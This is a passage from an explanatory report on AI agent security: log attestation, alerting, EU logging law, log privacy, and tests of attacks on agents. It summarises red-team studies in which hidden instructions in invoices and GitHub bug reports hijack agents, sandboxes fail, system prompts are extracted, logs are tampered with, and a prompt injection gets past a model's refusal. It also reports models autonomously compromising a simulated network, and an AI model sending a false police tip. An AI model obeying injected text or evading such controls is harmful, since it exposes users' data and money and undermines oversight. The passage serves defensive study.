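A log can also be wrong about which software produced it, for example if a vendor logs the approved model's name while running a cheaper one. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes joining each record of an action to an attestation report. The agent's software creates an action evidence package, a signed record of what the agent did, who authorised it and the outcome. The server then produces the usual attestation report, including a measurement of the model, and its security chip also signs a hash of the outcome.

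The action and the platform receive separate verdicts. The action is authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and the platform is attested, contested (its measurements don't match the approved ones) or expired. The most revealing combination is an authorised action on a contested platform, where the log looks fine but the machine wasn't running the software the operator claimed.

Sokolov tested the idea on an emulated chip with an invented action. The verifier accepted the correct report, detected a changed model measurement and an old report, and rejected a false outcome attached to a genuine report. This shows that the steps work together, but the test didn't use real hardware or a real agent, and the model measurement was a placeholder rather than a hash of an actual model.

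An evidence package ties a record to a particular machine state, which an ordinary log can't do. The log can still be incomplete, because an operator can choose not to create a package for an action. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest attesting the gateway that every tool call must pass through, so that outsiders can check that it runs the published logging code. But if no rule forbids payments to unregistered accounts, the payment to the thief would still receive the best possible verdict, "authorised" and "attested".

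### Noticing in time

Suppose the forty copies of the accounts agent each produce 1,000 entries a day. At 512 bytes each, that is about 20 MB, which costs almost nothing to store. But a person who spent ten seconds on each entry would need 111 hours to read one day's log, so software has to select which entries people see.

Consistent fields make logs much easier to search. In one test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for a safety check returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only that entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions, so real investigations may be harder.

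The company can set up alerts for a few events that matter:

- The bank has a payment that isn't in the agent's log.
- The agent's log has a gap, or its hash doesn't match the one the bank holds.
- A rule refuses a payment to an unregistered account.

A refused payment deserves attention even though no money has moved, because it may be the first sign that an invoice contains hidden instructions. The company can then quarantine the invoice before other copies of the agent read it. Kasselman and colleagues also recommend comparing events across agents, tools and services, since an attack may look harmless in any one log. If the company uses a language model to review the log, any invoice text copied into the log could manipulate that model.

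An alert also has to reach someone who can act on it. About two months passed before anyone found and reported a false tip that an Anthropic model had sent to the police. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. The company should compare its payments with the bank's records at least daily. A monthly check would be too slow, because a thief could empty the receiving account within hours. The company should also rely on rules, not alerts, to stop a payment before it leaves.

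### Logging duties in EU law

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring once the system is in use. The article lists the required contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the article doesn't require cryptographic protection against tampering.

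Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Providers are the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to FireTail's *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026).

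None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the official text on EUR-Lex gives two dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a vendor replaces an agent's model every few months, whether the rules cover that agent will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant change.

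Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it does or which product it belongs to. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so an agent that screens job applicants could be high-risk. The accounts agent probably wouldn't be, even if Alice's company operated in the EU, because it only pays invoices. The company keeps a log for practical reasons, such as resolving a dispute with the bank.

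Two technical standards are meant to fill in the details. ISO/IEC 24970 will set out common requirements for logging in AI systems and a model for the information in the logs. It became a final draft in spring 2026, and Zhao reports that it went to its final vote (stage 50.20) on 28 August. Its European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), refers to the ISO standard and adds requirements tied to the AI Act, including how to decide which events to log. By late September the European standard was awaiting approval, and companies could not yet rely on a finished version of either.

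### Logs and privacy

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a payment also records what Alice worked on and when, whom the company pays, and perhaps what suppliers wrote in their emails. An intruder who reads the log may learn more from it than from any single mailbox. Tamper protection makes this worse because the company can't delete a name from an old entry without breaking the chain.

The usual solution is to keep sensitive contents out of the chain. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the chain contains hashes and basic details such as the time and the tool's name, while the contents are encrypted and stored separately. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three payments gets three keys and can't read the other entries.

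The company erases an entry's contents by destroying the entry's key. In this design, it must also destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, since anyone with the batch key can recompute the keys of individual entries. The chain still verifies because it covers only the hash. *aiAuthZ* instead clears the encrypted contents after a set period, keeps the decision and its hash, and adds an entry to record this. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying keys satisfies EU data protection law depends on the circumstances, including whether the remaining details can still identify someone.

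A hash can also reveal the contents it was computed from if they have few possible values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, so anyone with its hash can try them all within minutes. The logger should therefore add a long random value to the contents before hashing and erase that value when it erases the contents.

The company still has to decide how long to keep its log records. If it deletes them too soon, they may be gone by the time a false note in the agent's memory causes a payment. A reasonable compromise would be to delete the text of emails and invoices after a few months, but keep the account number, amount, rule and approval for as long as the company keeps its other payment records. Zhao similarly recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to check a claim and that access to it be limited.

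## How the mechanisms hold up in complete agent systems

Alice's company would probably install a finished agent rather than build its own sandbox, credential broker and log. The agent's developers would have chosen and configured some of these protections, and a gap between two of them could make both useless. Testing each mechanism separately rarely reveals such gaps, so researchers have also attacked complete agents.

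### The model as an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, which has to stay secure whatever its users do. A user of a shared computer may be malicious or may fall for a phishing email, so the kernel checks each request instead of relying on the user's judgment. In their comparison, the language model is the user:

| Part of an agent | Operating-system equivalent | Role |
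|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Requests actions, but isn't trusted |
| Harness | Kernel | Checks requests and carries them out |
| Tools | System calls | Offer a fixed way to request an action |
| Skills | Programs | Combine several actions |
| The model's input | Memory | Holds temporary data |
| Files | Disk storage | Keep data between sessions |
| Message gateway | Network connection | Handles outside communication |

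An operating system gives each running program its own memory, so a payroll program's data stays hidden from an email program. An agent's tools, however, share a single input. Pirch and colleagues found no attempt to separate the tools' results in the four agents they studied. They suggest giving each tool call a separate input with only the data it needs.

A malicious skill may also be able to replace a trusted tool with its own program, which the harness then runs under the trusted tool's name. An ordinary program can't replace the kernel's system calls in this way.

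The comparison with conventional computers has two limits. A processor can block the execution of memory marked as data, but a language model has no equally reliable protection against following instructions in its data. Skills also differ from programs because they describe how to reach a goal instead of giving fixed instructions. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model and the rest of its input, so a reviewer who approves a skill knows less about what will happen than one who approves a program.

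### Sixteen attacks on four agents

Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents that run on the user's own computer and take requests through messaging apps. OpenClaw, the original, appeared in November 2025 and had more than 100 published vulnerabilities within about five months. IronClaw is a rewrite that prioritizes security. Nanobot keeps its core loop below 6,000 lines of code so that people can review it. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls.

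The researchers assumed that an attacker could manipulate the model, and tested whether the software around it would limit the damage:

1. They installed each agent in its own virtual machine and saved a snapshot.
2. Before each trial, they restored the snapshot so that earlier attacks couldn't affect the result.
3. They attacked through messages from a person allowed to talk to the agent (eleven attacks) or through a malicious skill (five attacks).
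4. A monitor in the kernel recorded events such as file changes and network connections, including those of any programs or containers the agent started.
5. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials.

The kernel monitor matters because an agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did, and a later action might undo the effects of an earlier one before anyone checks.

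| Type of attack | Number | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Running unapproved commands or code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Crossing between users, skills or memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching protected files and settings | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contacting unapproved people or sites | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tampering with logs or audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
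| Total successful | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In the first, one user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. If Alice and a colleague shared such an agent, the colleague could find out what Alice had told it about a disputed invoice. In the second, a user had the agent message a stranger, although the developers had designed these agents only to reply to people who wrote to them.

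Sandboxing made the clearest difference. The five attacks in the third row tried to overwrite the agent's code, extract its system prompt, read secrets from its environment, steal credentials and change its settings. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which doesn't use a sandbox by default. Nanobot's sandbox stopped all five. IronClaw and NemoClaw each stopped four, but small mistakes let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and read NemoClaw's system prompt.

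NemoClaw ran the whole agent in one sandbox, which protected most of the computer from it but didn't isolate the users and skills inside from one another. All five attacks that crossed between them succeeded.

Seven attacks worked on IronClaw and seven on Nanobot, but only twelve applied to IronClaw, compared with fifteen for Nanobot. The four that didn't apply to IronClaw all relied on a malicious skill. They tried to download and run new code, read another skill's data, corrupt the agent's memory and evade a security audit. Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's result partly to its smaller set of features. The totals count every attack equally, although changing an agent's security settings is usually more serious than making it fetch a web page.

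### Other models and stricter settings

The main tests used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. The researchers repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three others:

| Model | Successful attacks on OpenClaw | Successful attacks on IronClaw |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

With GPT-5.5, fewer attacks succeeded on OpenClaw than on IronClaw, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The researchers adapted some prompts when a model refused an attack on IronClaw, and to save money they didn't do this for OpenClaw. The lower numbers for OpenClaw therefore reflect how often a model refused an attack written for a different model, whereas a real attacker would try again after a refusal. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refused to reveal another user's secret on IronClaw, a simple prompt injection changed its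 response. GPT-5.5 returned only a redacted version of the secret, but the harness had still let it read the secret.

Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model makes little difference to many of the attacks. The IronClaw results support this well, but the OpenClaw results are too uneven to show how much a better model helps.

The researchers mostly used default or recommended settings, because ordinary users can't be expected to know which ones to change. The results are therefore a fair guide to what people are running, but not to the best protection each agent can offer. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because the documentation recommends it. Someone who installed Nanobot without reading that advice would have less protection than the table suggests, while an OpenClaw user who enabled its sandbox might prevent some of the attacks that succeeded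 in the tests.

### Penetration tests of two commercial agents

Commercial developers usually have stricter code reviews than open-source projects and more to lose from a security failure. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reports what a team at IBM Research found when it attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025. The team had the first product's code, which sped up the work, but believes a determined outsider could have found the same flaws.

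The first product helped developers fix bugs on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the agent read it, looked for the fault and could propose a change to the code. Anyone able to file a report could hide instructions in text that GitHub didn't display but the agent read. If a report contradicted the code, the agent often relied on the report. An attacker could therefore influence the proposed fix, or even run programs on the server that hosted the agent. From there, the testers reached stored copies of other customers' projects.

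The developers had three defences, and each depended on an assumption that turned out to be false:

- They relied on the owner's approval. In their view, anyone who tagged a report was "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent." But the owner couldn't see the hidden text.
- They let the agent run only commands on an approved list. Some of those commands could start other programs through little-known options.
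- They relied on cloud monitoring that had worked for ordinary applications. It raised no alarm because the malicious activity came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents and tools. Its designers imposed few restrictions because they expected customers to add safeguards before deploying an agent. The underlying model identified one request as potentially unsafe but still wrote and ran the code. A debugging feature also let customers run their own code without involving the model, so even a model that refused every unsafe request would not have prevented this. The container had unrestricted outbound access and held certificates and details of internal systems. It also kept files between sessions, which could expose one customer's data to another.

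Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent: sandboxing, fine-grained access control, checks on what enters and leaves the agent, and logging designed for agents. They consider role-based permissions insufficient and prefer rules based on attributes such as who owns the project. They recommend agent-specific logging because the products didn't always record the agent's internal steps, and conventional monitoring seldom stopped an action in progress, as developers didn't want to slow the agent down.

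Two products are too few to establish how common these flaws are, but they show that a company shouldn't assume a commercial agent's developers have isolated it properly, even if they have reviewed its code.

The IBM team also reviewed OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. Its access rules can apply to the whole system, an agent, a session or a tool, and the order of priority among them is complicated. A user can easily write a valid policy that doesn't do what they intended, and an automated audit won't detect the mistake. The team considers another risk intrinsic, unlike ordinary bugs that developers can fix. OpenClaw normally runs with all its user's privileges, so an attacker who manipulates it could make it rewrite its own code and switch off its protections.

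Any agent that runs with the user's full privileges carries that risk, but other agents can avoid it. In the tests by Pirch and colleagues, the other three agents all prevented an attacker from overwriting their code. However, a confined agent can't do some things its user can, such as update the operating system.

### A more capable attacker

The attacks in both studies needed little skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes what a much more capable attacker can do. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that the institute uses to test whether a model can plan and carry out an entire attack without human help. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

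| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The five hours in the title refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute hadn't seen models do in earlier tests. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model the institute had tested by then, completed an easier network in only three of ten attempts.

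The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to attacks. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended, though it gave them no login credentials. But the models had no internet access, and the institute thinks they are probably capable of more than the test showed. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

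The accidental head start makes the result weaker evidence about an outsider trying to break in but more relevant to agents, because a company's own agent already works inside its network, usually with credentials. If an attacker takes over an agent running a model of this strength, the company's internal defences would be in much the same situation as Zero Energy's. The attacker would still have to get past the model's safeguards, which the test didn't measure.

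An attacker might also use a downloaded model with its safeguards removed. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. A later comparison found smaller gaps, but the institute warns that this result doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

For Alice's company, an attacker's speed matters as much as its skill. A median-length attack that began at 5.30 p.m. would end before 9 the next morning, so a daily log review might come too late. The company needs alerts that reach someone overnight, or automatic rules that disconnect an agent when it starts exploring the network. Even if an intruder took over the whole network, the bank's own payment limit would still apply.

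### Old mechanisms or new ones

Researchers disagree about whether failures like these call for new security mechanisms. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, a co-author of the AIMS draft, argues that agents suffer from "an assembly gap", not a gap in standards. Lombardo thinks the industry has already solved most of the problem for other cloud software and now has to connect the pieces. OpenAI, Anthropic and the data company Snowflake have recently begun to accept workload identities in place of static API keys. Pirch and colleagues similarly expect that combining the protections found in different agents would improve security without new research.

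Tran and colleagues object that conventional access control authenticates a party once and then applies fixed permissions, with little regard for why an agent requests data, what it has already done or who will eventually receive the data. Boundaries set in advance also work poorly for agents, because agents' connections change during a task. Some commenters on NIST's August post about agent identity likewise doubt that static identities suit agents.

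The two sides are closer than this suggests. Tran and colleagues say that network engineers have already built the necessary mechanisms for other purposes. They base their proposal on a 1984 argument that favours putting a function at a network's endpoints when only the endpoints can do the job completely. A manipulated agent can't reliably block its own leaks, so they conclude that the check belongs outside it. Lombardo accepts that agents choose their actions as they go, and lists places where existing standards fall short. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the remaining problem fixed rules can handle.

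The results for the four agents provide a rough test of Pirch and colleagues' claim. Ten attacks were each blocked by at least one agent, so an agent that combined the best protections of all four might have stopped those ten. Another four succeeded on every agent that had the features they needed, which IronClaw did not. The last two, reading another user's data and messaging strangers, worked on every agent. Combining existing protections would therefore have helped a great deal but wouldn't have stopped every attack.

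Stopping those last two attacks doesn't require a new mechanism either. The harness could keep separate sessions and files for each user, as operating systems have done for decades, and send messages only to approved recipients. Better identification alone wouldn't have helped, because the researchers assumed that the agents had already identified each user correctly. The agents failed to use that identity when deciding what data to reveal.

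The other failures vary in how far established methods can fix them:

| Failure | Kind of fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox is off by default | Configuration | Turn it on |
| Containers can contact any outside computer | Configuration | Block outbound traffic by default |
| Containers keep secrets and old files | Configuration | Start each session in a clean container |
| Approved commands can start other programs | Design of the rule | Have the kernel restrict what any command can reach |
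| Users share one store of conversations | Design of the harness | Separate each user's data |
| Outsiders' text can direct the model | Design of current models | No complete remedy, so limit the resulting actions |
| A permitted action is wrong in context | Limits of fixed rules | Add narrower rules, human review or context-based checks |

Most of these failures support Lombardo's position, including nearly all of those that let the IBM team move from one manipulated agent to other customers' data. The monitoring failure partly supports Tran and colleagues, because the system trusted any activity from inside. But a conventional firewall rule would have blocked the connection the testers used to control the server.

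Their objection is strongest for the last row. The GitHub agent was supposed to propose code changes, so a harmful change was within its permissions. A context-based check might flag that a bug report about a spelling mistake had led to a change in the login code. However, Tran and colleagues haven't tested their design, and a check that relies on a model could accept a false bug report, as the agent did.

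Zero Energy doesn't settle the dispute. The models got in even though its designers followed many established practices, so careful assembly doesn't guarantee security against an attacker this strong. But the institute tested a company network, not the agent controls that either side proposes, and the test had no defenders, who are one of the most important conventional protections.

In practice, "assembly" already includes some new design. Lombardo describes a draft called OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, which is meant for approvals in the middle of a task. Suppose the accounts agent asks the bank to pay an unregistered account:

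1. The bank holds the payment and returns a signed challenge that describes it.
2. The agent passes the challenge to the software that Alice uses.
3. That software sends the challenge to the authorization server, which asks Alice to approve the payment.
4. If she agrees, the server issues a token for that transaction only.

The design uses familiar tokens and signatures in a new order. The bank decides when to ask for approval, so a manipulated agent can't skip that step. In CIBA, the existing method, the agent's software makes that decision.
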